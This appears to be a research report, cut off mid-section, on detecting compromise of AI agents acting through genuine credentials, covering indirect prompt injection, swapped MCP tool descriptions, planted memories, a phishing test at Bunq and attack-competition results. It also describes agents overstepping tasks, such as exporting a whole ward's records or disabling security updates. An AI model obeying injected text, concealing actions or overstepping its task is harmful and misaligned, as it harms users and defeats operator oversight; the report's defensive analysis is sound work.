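# Detecting compromise of AI agents that act with legitimate credentials on trusted tools

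## What counts as a compromise when the agent's credentials and tools are genuine?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act through tools, such as by reading a customer's transactions, looking up a patient's record or sending a payment. The agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. Other systems require proof of identity before they serve a request, so the operator gives the agent credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) similar to those staff use.

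An agent is compromised when an outsider's instructions, rather than those of its operator or user, determine what it does. The outsider need not steal a password or install malicious software, which security teams usually look for. They can do it by placing text where the agent will later read it, such as in an email, a referral letter or the description field of a bank transfer. The agent then acts under its own login, within its own permissions and through tools its operator chose, and little of the compromise is visible.

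### What happens when an agent runs

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent system as one or more generative AI models and the surrounding software, known as scaffolding, that lets a model use tools. The model only produces text. The scaffolding sends it a prompt containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools, and the model outputs either an answer or a request to use one of the tools. If the output is a tool request, the scaffolding carries it out with the agent's credential, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer. A tool call is one such request with its arguments and result, and a trace is the ordered record of the tool calls in one task.

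Suppose a clerk asks a hospital's agent which of tomorrow's patients still lack a blood test. The agent might first fetch the appointment list, then the laboratory results for the patients on it. If the second call returns an error, the agent may try another tool. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that nobody can determine the exact sequence beforehand, and they regard this as the feature that makes agents work well. It also means the operator has no fixed program to check the agent's actions against.

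Until recently, developers had to configure each connection between a model and an outside service by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives these connections a common format. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard, mentions querying electronic health records among its sensitive uses, and warns that adoption has outpaced the protocol's security model.

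MCP divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the conversation with the model, such as a bank's chat assistant. It creates a client for each outside service, and each client talks to exactly one server, which offers the tools. The client first requests a list of the server's tools, which includes each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it expects. To use a tool, the client sends its name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, gives an example in which the client sends the tool name "get_weather" and the location "New York" and receives a few lines of text about the weather. Each request must also include the protocol version and some details of the client software, but no required field gives the reason for the call.

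The server has no other way to learn the reason for a request. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. This keeps services separate, but it also splits the evidence between server and host. A server that holds patient records can check whether a caller may open a given record, but only the host has the conversation that led to the request.

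Tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are "model-controlled", meaning that the model's output can trigger a call without anyone pressing a button. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. Authentication is also optional. Errico and colleagues describe some servers that give each user a separate login and others that accept a single token shared across an organisation.

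### Why a model can take data for instructions

In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as part of a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the documents that tools return as one stretch of text, the context window, and predicts what comes next from all of it.

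The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws this contrast in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Researchers have tried to detect malicious text, to mark for the model which parts are data, and to train models to prioritise actual instructions over text in the data that resembles them. The NCSC objects that all these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the centre thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed as SQL injection can be. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters and role labels are useful engineering but do not create a hard security boundary.

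The Record, a security news outlet, retells an NCSC example in which a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The model may treat the sentence as a command rather than as part of the document. Models ignore many such sentences, but nothing in the context window guarantees that they will. The question of how often these attacks succeed belongs with the comparison of prevention and detection.

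### The routes by which an outsider gets in

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, offers a compact notation for where outside text can enter. It treats an agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution,

$$p_\theta(a \mid x, e, m, h),$$

where *a* is the action and *θ* stands for the model's parameters. The action depends on the current conversation *x*, on the environment *e* (retrieved documents and tool descriptions), on stored memory and configuration *m*, and on the surrounding software and its policies *h*. An outsider who can write into *e* or *m* can shift the distribution without touching the model or the credentials.

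Indirect prompt injection works through the documents in *e*. The attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read as data, and the agent follows them. Errico and colleagues stress that this takes little access, since someone who can file a support ticket or send a calendar invitation may be able to reach an agent they could never log in to. The consequences depend on the agent's other connections. Errico and colleagues borrow the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. If an agent meets all three conditions, a sentence in a support ticket can cause it to send data from an internal database outside the organisation, even though the attacker has no access to the database.

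Tool descriptions are also part of *e*, and operators are less likely to think of them as a risk. When someone connects an MCP server, the host adds the server's tool names and descriptions to the agent's prompt, and many hosts do not show users the full text by default. A description can therefore carry instructions unrelated to the tool, and it can change after approval. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages it had fetched from the genuine server.

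Planted memories work through *m*. Many agents keep notes between tasks or search a store of documents that they treat as background knowledge. An attacker who adds a false fact or a rule to these notes or documents can affect tasks that begin long afterwards. Matsuoka concentrates on dormant rules, which don't change the agent's behaviour until some condition is met, such as a particular combination of topics in an incoming email. The text that planted the rule may then be absent from the conversation where the harm occurs, and deleting the email that triggered the rule leaves the rule in place.

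All of these routes can lead to the same trace, but Matsuoka points out that they require different forensic evidence. For an injection, investigators need the document as the agent read it. For an altered tool description, they need the wording in force when the agent called the tool, which may differ from the wording that someone approved. For a planted memory, the useful record is the history of what wrote to the memory store and when.

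Two related problems fall outside the definition. NIST lists backdoors deliberately built into a model as a separate category of risk, since the fault lies in *θ*. A tool can also become malicious without influencing the model. Errico and colleagues describe how, in September 2025, an unofficial server for the email service Postmark began silently copying every message to an attacker. The agents using it sent the emails they were supposed to send, and the server's new code made the copies.

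### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff gave a compiler permission to write files in its system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data were lost.

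The checks all worked, but Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who had started it and the company that had installed it, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. Tymshare tried a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that each name a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not provide a capability for it.

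The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The word "inherently" distinguishes the model from Hardy's compiler, which kept the user's file name and its own file name separate in its code, so an engineer could attach the right authority to each. In an agent, the operator's text and the stranger's text are already mixed by the time the model composes a tool call, and the call carries the agent's authority whichever text prompted it.

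The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent that becomes a confused deputy. The agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted identity performs each action, the audit logs "appear legitimate", which delays detection.

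The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy problem" in a narrower sense, for a flaw in certain login arrangements that lets an attacker exploit a user's earlier consent to obtain an access token. Someone who writes into an agent's context window does not need to obtain a credential.

### A two-cent transfer at Bunq

A test at Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers, shows the whole sequence. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* how their security firm, Blue41, tested the assistant in the bank's app. The testers' only action was to send a customer account €0.02 with crafted text in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked an ordinary question about recent transactions, the assistant fetched them, and the description entered its context window with the rest.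 The reply contained a fake request from the bank to log in again, a phishing message that could draw on the customer's real transaction details.

This account of a controlled demonstration comes from Blue41, the firm that ran it. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that other defences fall short, and its write-up does not include the attack's success rate. The mechanism is still credible because it requires nothing beyond what the NCSC describes. Blue41 and the bank then discussed remedies, including withholding unneeded transaction fields from the model and restricting outbound links. Blue41 reports that the measures the bank adopted resolved the flaw.

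The write-up sets out the steps and not the bank's logs. With ordinary logging, the systems along the way would have recorded roughly this:

| System | What it would have recorded | Why the step was in order |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | An incoming transfer of €0.02, with sender, time and description | Anyone with a bank account may send money and describe the payment |
| Banking app | The customer's login and question | The right customer, on the customer's own device |
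| Transaction store | A read of that customer's recent transactions by the assistant | The customer had asked for them |
| Guardrail (a filter for malicious text) | A check with no alarm | The description did not look malicious by itself |
| Language model | The prompt and the reply, if the bank keeps them | Answering questions is the assistant's job |
| Banking app | A message from the assistant on the customer's screen | The assistant is a genuine part of the app |

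Each step was authorised. The harm lies in the link between the first row and the last, where a stranger's words shaped a message that appeared under the bank's name. To notice this, someone would have to compare the payment description with the reply, but in many organisations different teams look after payments and the assistant.

The trace reveals even less than the table suggests, because the customer's question and the attack both require the same single read of the transaction list. A monitor that looked only at tool calls would see no difference, since only the wording of the answer changes. A second version of the write-up, Blue41's *Securing a European bank's financial AI assistant*, lists changes that a compromised assistant may show, including links to outside websites and the omission of information it would normally display. A compromised assistant with permission to make payments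 could leave more obvious evidence and do more damage.

### Stolen tokens and agents that overstep

Suppose a hospital finds in its logs that, at 2:10, the agent's account opened 400 patient records and sent a file to an outside address. At least three explanations fit that entry, and only one is that the agent was compromised.

In the first case, a referral letter contained hidden instructions and the agent followed them. In the second, someone had copied the agent's token and used it to call the records server directly, so the model never ran. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* warns that attackers can obtain tokens from client storage or logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say theft is easier when organisations leave tokens unchanged for long periods or share them among several agents. They add that a thief who acts under the agent's identity bypasses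 any limits on the agent's behaviour.

The third history has no attacker. A clerk asked the agent to send one patient's file to a partner clinic. The tool for single records returned an error, so the agent exported the files of the whole ward instead. Errico and colleagues use the term "inadvertent adversary" for an agent like this, which makes well-formed calls and follows the available policies but still leaks data through the way it pursues the task. NIST also treats harm from uncompromised models as a separate category. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts.

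| Sign | Outsider steers the agent | Thief uses the agent's token | Agent oversteps its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid credential at the tool's server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted tool, well-formed call | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Matching call in the host's trace | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unfamiliar network address or client software | No | Often | No |
| Outside text that accounts for the action | Yes, though perhaps from an earlier task | No | No |
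| Harm stops when the operator replaces the token | No | Usually | No |

A tool's server normally checks the first two rows, which do not distinguish the cases. Token theft is the easiest case to identify if the hospital can compare the server's log with the host's trace and look for calls that the agent never made. Poor handling of credentials can make even this test unreliable. If a whole organisation shares one token, the logs record all actions under one identity. Model Context Protocol guidance also forbids servers to pass a client's token to other services unchecked, partly because those services' logs may then attribute requests to the wrong source.

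Telling a steered agent from one that overstepped is harder, because both leave a complete and genuine trace. The difference lies in what the agent had read, but finding an outsider's request there does not establish which occurred, because many agents handle such requests routinely. For example, a referral letter may properly ask a hospital to send a patient's history to a named specialist, and an agent that sends it is following the hospital's referral policy. If the letter asks for the histories of everyone on the ward, no hospital policy covers the request. An investigator therefore has to know what the operator had authorised the agent to do at other people's request, and few operators will have written that down in enough detail to decide a close case.

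An insider can cause the same confusion. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The employee has used the agent's authority just as Hardy's user used the compiler's. But the instruction came openly from a user of the system, so by the definition above nobody has compromised the agent, even though it deleted the firewall's traffic logs.

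## How does detecting a compromise differ from preventing one?

Prevention means stopping outside text from steering an agent, or limiting what a steered agent can do. Detection means looking for evidence that prevention has failed. An operator can be good at one and poor at the other. A bank whose assistant resists 999 of 1,000 injections has strong prevention, but it still needs a way to find the one that worked.

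### What each kind of prevention leaves open

NIST sorts security controls for agents into those in the model, those in the system around it and those that rely on human oversight. Developers build controls into the model by showing it injected instructions during training until it learns to ignore most of them. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that such training made its Gemini models much better at ignoring injections without significantly hurting their performance on ordinary tasks. It also said that no model is completely immune and that the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

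An attacker who cannot steer an agent may still be able to disrupt it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of injection tests run on 19 models, attackers took control in 19.6% of runs on average. They took control of Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its rate of completing the user's own task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attack text was present.

Input filters inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that its filters, called probes, cut an automated attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks from 2.68% to 0.39%. But a filter can miss text that looks harmless by itself, as the payment description at Bunq did. Planted memories are even harder to catch because a filter may have cleared the text long before the agent acts on it, as Anthropic (2026) points out in a letter answering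 NIST's request for information. By then, the action looks like normal reasoning from notes the agent already treats as reliable.

Narrow permissions work whatever the model has read, because no injection can make an agent send money if it has no payment tool. But they can't block the actions the agent's job requires. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 test cases in simulated workplaces, including finance and healthcare administration, and hid harmful text in instruction files, emails or web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the harmful action in 40.0% of cases on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, and in 45.8% on NemoClaw, which adds network restrictions and isolates files. The restrictions did not lower the rate, probably because many of the harms broke no network or file rule. For example, an agent asked for a payment summary can put the attacker's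 account number in it while writing only the file it was supposed to write.

A stricter approach prevents untrusted content from determining which actions an agent takes. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, name CaMeL and FIDES as designs that apply systems security principles to agents. In a simple version, one model sees only the user's request and fixes the list of tool calls before the agent opens any outside document. A second model, which has no tools, reads the document and supplies the values missing from those calls.

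Suppose a clerk asks a hospital's agent to book the appointment requested in a referral letter. The plan is to read the letter, extract the patient's name and the clinic, and make one booking. Hidden text in the letter cannot add a step that exports records, but it can still supply the wrong clinic, because the agent takes the clinic from the letter. The design would also have done little at Bunq, where the task needed only one read and an answer, and the harm was in the answer's wording. It also works poorly for any task in which the next step depends on what the document says, which includes much of the work people want agents for.

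Human approval is the last of the common measures. Anthropic objects in its letter that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of using an agent, and that the person might as well do the task. Operators can reserve approval for consequential actions, but the approver must then be able to recognise a bad one. When a payment is well formed and the supplier is plausible, the approver has little sign of a problem unless the screen also shows which document the account number came from.

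### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, worked with AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) to run a public competition testing how often prevention fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models in three weeks.

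Each scenario gave participants a half-finished task and control over one piece of content that the agent would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one example, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary.

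Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Attempts succeeded more often against agents that call tools (4.82%), the kind a bank or hospital is most likely to deploy, than against coding agents (2.51%). For each model, successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts.

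These rates undercount hijackings because of the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those runs also met the conditions on the reply. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the runs with a harmful action met them. So the reply sometimes reveals a compromise, but an operator who relies on users to notice will miss the attacks that the competition rewarded.

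The attackers had other advantages. They could read the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of rates in real deployments. The test did not include attacks that unfold over several turns.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

Gray Swan now repeats the competition and turns the attacks that transfer best between models into a benchmark. Anthropic reports results for Fable 5.1 on a version with 1,804 attacks, where an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests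 Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% when the attack arrives directly through chat, and higher rates when it arrives through tools and outside content.

These figures depend heavily on who is attacking. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts against Opus 5 on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark, and the same model scored 4.8% on the enlarged version. When Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 without probes rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker had practised on the scenarios used to score it.

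Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in November 2026 using a different method. Attacks reused from the human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Yet an automated attacker could still reliably make models follow instructions hidden in tool results, and more capable attackers succeeded more often. The target actions were deliberately harmless, such as logging a health reading while booking a tutoring session. This separates a model's tendency to follow injected instructions from its ability to recognize dangerous ones, but it also means the results may overstate how easily an attacker could cause a theft. The Gemini tests also excluded Google's protections outside the model.

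### Why a small failure rate still matters

If an attack succeeds with probability *q* each time an agent meets one, it fails with probability 1 − *q*. The chance that *n* independent exposures all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* = 0.1% and *n* = 2,000, the risk is about 86%. To keep it below 1% over the same 2,000 exposures, *q* would have to be about one in 200,000.

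An exposure here means an encounter with attack text, not with just any outside document. Suppose a hospital's agent reads 2,000 letters a day and one in 1,000 carries an attack. With about two exposures a day and the same *q*, the chance of at least one attack succeeding is about 0.2% a day, or 52% over a year. The real share of poisoned documents is unknown and probably differs greatly between organisations. In its March 2026 letter, Anthropic judged that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than from attacking agents, and expected this to change as agents gained access to more valuable things.

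The formula assumes that exposures are independent and equally dangerous, but Anthropic's tests show that this can be far from true. Gray Swan's first automated attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 27 scenarios, but it would have done so in nearly all 40 if every attempt had had the same 2.68% chance. Some scenarios were easy for the attacker and others close to impossible. An agent that does one job repeatedly resembles a single scenario, so its risk may be far above or below what an average rate implies.

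Copies of the same attack also break the assumption. An attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, and the agents that summarise it may all run the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. The chance that every copy fails is higher than the formula gives, but if one succeeds, many others probably will too.

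*q* does not stay fixed either, because attackers learn from failures and can reuse attacks that worked elsewhere. The 44 attacks in the benchmark that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against each of the other models. The operator can also end the series of exposures by noticing an early attempt and closing the route.

### What each observes, and what its errors cost

Prevention and detection use different evidence and happen at different times. A monitor that examines an agent's proposed action and can stop it falls between the two.

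| | Prevention before the agent acts | Monitor that can block an action | Detection after the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Incoming text, or only the task and the permissions | The proposed tool call and the trace so far | Completed traces, other systems' logs, consequences |
| When it decides | When the operator designs the agent, or as content arrives | After the model requests a call and before the scaffolding runs it | Seconds to months after the action |
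| Cost of a miss | The agent is compromised, though later checks may limit the harm | The harmful action goes ahead | The harm continues until someone notices by other means |
| Cost of a false alarm | The agent loses a harmless document or refuses a proper task | A legitimate payment or order waits | Staff investigate nothing, and may suspend a useful agent |
| How testers measure it | Attack success rate, and how much ordinary work the agent completes | Harmful calls stopped, and legitimate calls stopped by mistake | Detection rate, false-alarm rate and time to detect |

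The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. Time to detect is the time between the first harmful action and the operator learning of it. A low attack success rate is not evidence about any of these three measures, and a detector that does very well on all three lowers the attack success rate only if someone acts on its alarms.

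An operator can multiply prevention and detection results only if testers measured the detector on attacks that had already got past prevention. In that case, if 1% of 1,000 attacks succeed and the detector flags 90% of the successes, one attack goes unnoticed. Attacks that get past prevention are not a random sample. An injection worded like ordinary business correspondence is more likely to pass a filter, and it may also lead to actions that look like ordinary business. Anthropic uses one layer on incoming data and another on outgoing actions, and says an attack must defeat both independently. This is more plausible than it would be for two text filters because the layers examine different evidence, but an operator would have to test them together to know.

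### An alert about an attempt

An alert from an injection filter shows that text resembling an instruction has arrived, but not whether the agent followed it. If a perfect filter had flagged each of the 272,000 attempts in the Gray Swan competition, about 97% of its alerts would have been for attacks that failed under the competition's rules. An operator who reported every alert as a compromise would vastly overstate the damage. A high number of alerts wouldn't show that the defences worked, either.

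The text may not even be an attack, as with the referral letter that properly asks a hospital to send a patient's history to a specialist. The later discussion of accuracy covers how often real detectors make this kind of mistake.

The absence of an alert proves equally little. A filter may miss the text, or the agent may have stored it before the filter existed. To establish a compromise, the operator has to use the trace as well as the alert to connect the outside text to something the agent did: a call that the user's request did not require, an argument copied from a stranger's document, or a reply that contains the stranger's message.

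Alerts about attempts are still useful. When one letter is flagged, the operator can search the traces of other agents that read the same letter, or that read similar ones before anyone updated the filter. Repeated attempts to target one payment field also suggest that someone knows how the agent works.

### Monitors that can block a pending action

The scaffolding around a model is a natural place to intervene, since nothing happens outside the agent until the scaffolding carries out a requested call. A monitor there can compare the proposed call with the user's task and what the agent has read, then allow it, stop it or hold it for a person to review. The monitor uses the same evidence as a detector, but it can also prevent harm because it acts before the call runs.

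Anthropic's "auto mode" is a working example. It combines the probes on incoming text with a classifier, a model that identifies dangerous tool calls and blocks them. In a test with 110 browser environments and ten attempts in each, attackers succeeded 29 times against Fable 5.1 without these safeguards and never with them. This is a strong result, but if the 110 environments were a random sample of all possible ones, it would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a weakness in up to about 2.7% of all environments. The testers had also developed the attacks against an earlier model, not against auto mode. Because they turned on both layers together and counted only attacks, the results don't show how much the classifier contributed or how many legitimate calls it would block.

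A blocked call deserves more attention than a filtered document. If the agent attempted a payment because of hidden text, it was already following an outsider's instructions, so it was compromised even though no money moved. The same text may have prompted earlier calls that looked harmless, or left a note in the agent's memory. An operator who treats the block as a success and lets the agent continue may miss both. However, a block doesn't prove that an outsider was involved, because an agent that oversteps its task on its own can propose the same call.

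Where the check runs also matters. At Bunq, the tool calls looked normal, so the check would have to cover the reply before the customer saw it.

### Does restrictive design make detection secondary?

In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests a weakness in how models learn to follow instructions in general. They conclude that training models is not enough, and that operators need designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted input from influencing which actions they choose. On this view, detection is at best a backup to prevention, because an alarm that comes after a recipient has withdrawn the money or a nurse has given the wrong dose is too late for the people harmed.

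Recent progress adds to the case for prioritizing prevention. Anthropic reports that attackers' success rate in its browser tests, without safeguards, fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. If prevention keeps improving at that pace, money spent on monitoring might improve safety more if it went to design instead. The Decoder compares Anthropic's claim of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because a test covers only the attacks it includes, and the results with stronger automated attackers show how quickly a reassuring rate can change.

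An agent barred from reading incoming letters, emails or payment descriptions can't be manipulated through them, but it is of little use to a hospital's booking office or a bank's customers. Anthropic's letter argues that the full value of agents requires "meaningful independence", with people setting the direction, reviewing results and intervening when something goes wrong. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from rules that permit this, but the point about usefulness doesn't depend on its motives. When an agent must take data from outside documents, even a strict design leaves that data open to manipulation, so the operator needs a way to detect when this has happened.

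Detection can prevent a loss only if operators detect the compromise and respond while the agent's action can still be undone. How long that is depends on the action, but operators have some control over it. For example, a bank can hold an agent's first payment to a new recipient for several hours, and a hospital can have a pharmacist check an agent's medication order before anyone gives the drug. In its request for information, NIST asks separately about detecting incidents after deployment and about how far organisations have got with undoing or rolling back an agent's unwanted actions.

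For disclosure, the period is close to zero because nobody can recall a patient record once an outsider has copied it. Early detection can't protect the first record, but it may protect the other 399 if the agent is sending them one by one. If the agent exports the whole ward's records at once, only a limit on exports or a check before the file leaves would help. Delays can also do harm. A supplier can usually wait until the afternoon for a payment, but a patient in an emergency can't wait an hour for a drug while a monitor gathers evidence, so the check on that order has to finish in seconds or a clinician has to make the decision.

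## Why do the alarms that banks and hospitals already have stay silent?

Most detection systems at banks and hospitals compare an event with known signs of a break-in, such as a login from an unfamiliar computer, or with the account holder's habits. A compromised agent often triggers neither check, because its login and tool calls are genuine. Some alarms can still go off, depending on what the attacker makes the agent do.

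### Login checks

A login check compares each sign-in attempt with what the organisation knows about the account. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems that investigate security incidents, gives sample log entries with the usual fields. In the normal entry, an employee signs in with a second factor, from a known device and an ordinary web browser. In the attack entry, someone in Eastern Europe reuses a stolen session on an unknown device, through a programming library instead of a browser. A simple rule on any of these fields would catch the attack.

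When an outsider uses a document to steer an agent, none of the fields changes. The agent signs in from the operator's server with the operator's token, and the check ends before the agent opens the document. An agent's ordinary login may resemble the sample attack, because agents commonly use tokens and programming libraries and have no phone to approve a second factor. To avoid constant alerts, an operator has to exempt the agent or write separate rules for it.

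Banks have a harder problem with agents that belong to their customers. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios in October, that major US banks had found unauthorised outside agents working inside customers' accounts. Mills said in an interview, quoted in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases the customers had given the agent their username or password. Most banks forbid this, but the agent still logs in with the correct details.

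Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills's sources said that many banks cannot tell whether the user asked for what an agent does in an account. The bank cannot look up the conversation that would settle this, because the customer or the agent's provider has it.

The report relies on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The report also gives no evidence that outsiders had steered any of the agents. An agent that misunderstood its user would look the same to the bank as one steered by an outsider.

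Several banks have responded by restricting outside agents, and most now allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see an account but not move money. This would stop an unwanted transfer, but it would not have stopped the attack at Bunq, which needed only read access.

### Malware detection

Antivirus software compares files with known malicious ones. Newer tools also look for suspicious behaviour, such as a document editor starting a command shell (a program for running system commands). An injection installs nothing, and the program that then sends the payment or opens the record is one the operator installed to do so.

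Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate agents from ordinary software. Their subject is unapproved agents that employees run on Windows computers, not agents that an outsider has compromised. They describe a running program *p* by two sets of observations,

$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p)),$$

where *β* is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections, and *ι* is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. Take an agent that repeatedly contacts a language model and runs commands. If its programmer replaces the model's address with that of a software download site, the result is an ordinary automation script with the same *β*. Canale and Soulis call the two programs "behavioural twins". Any detector that uses only *β* has to treat them alike, so it either misses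 the agent or flags the script.

Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which closely resembled agents. One behavioural rule flagged any script-running program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. It caught nine of the 12 agents but also flagged four of the harmless workloads, including all three that resembled agents. A broader rule caught ten agents and also flagged four harmless workloads. Their detector, which also checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, caught every agent in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

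That result overstates how well their detector works, as they acknowledge. They ran the test on one laptop, scanned each agent seconds after it started, and had already corrected the detector using some of the same cases. They also concede that a richer behavioural detector, which they did not test, might tell twins apart by details of timing. The failure of the two simple rules is better established, because it follows from how they built the twins.

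Identity solved their problem, but it doesn't help an operator find a compromise. A compromised agent and a healthy one are the same software contacting the same model service, so *ι* is identical. *β* will differ if the attacker wants something unusual, such as a new program or a connection to an unfamiliar site, but it may match if the attacker wants only an action the agent performs every day. In that case, the difference is in the text the agent has read, which malware detectors generally do not compare with its actions.

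### Agents that the IT department does not know about

Security staff can write separate rules for an agent only if they know it exists. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) reports a survey of 250 US health care leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. Twenty-eight percent said their organisation had agents in production, and another 44% said theirs was running pilots. In the same survey, 72% said deployment without formal IT approval happens at least occasionally.

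The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the survey for Imprivata, which sells access management and benefits if hospitals worry about uncontrolled agents. The 72% figure also does not show how many unapproved agents can open patient records. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes it as covering "AI tools or agents", so it may include simple chatbots, and a leader could answer yes because of a single unapproved trial.

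Even the number of agents in production is uncertain. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness*, based on a survey of US health care executives, found a similar share running pilots (43%) but only 3% with agents in live workflows. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of organisation or used different definitions of deployment.

In the Imprivata survey, 86% of leaders were confident that they could see, or would soon be able to see, what agents do. Yet 37% said their organisation gave agents identities and permissions in an ad hoc or unapproved way. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that only 17% of the leaders surveyed thought existing approaches to identity were sufficient without changes. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate survey of 151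 health care leaders, 70% of whom had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without the IT department's knowledge.

Technical searches can miss agents too. Canale and Soulis scanned a computer 40 times at random intervals while an agent on it connected intermittently to its model. Their detector, which normally scans once an hour, found the agent in 15 of those scans. Until someone finds such an agent, other systems record its actions under the account of the employee who runs it, and the alarms treat them as that employee's work.

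### Data-loss filters

A data-loss filter inspects data leaving the organisation, for example in emails and uploads. It searches for patterns such as card numbers, checks each file's sensitivity label (such as "Confidential"), and checks whether the destination is on a permitted list. The filter works best when data leaves in its original form.

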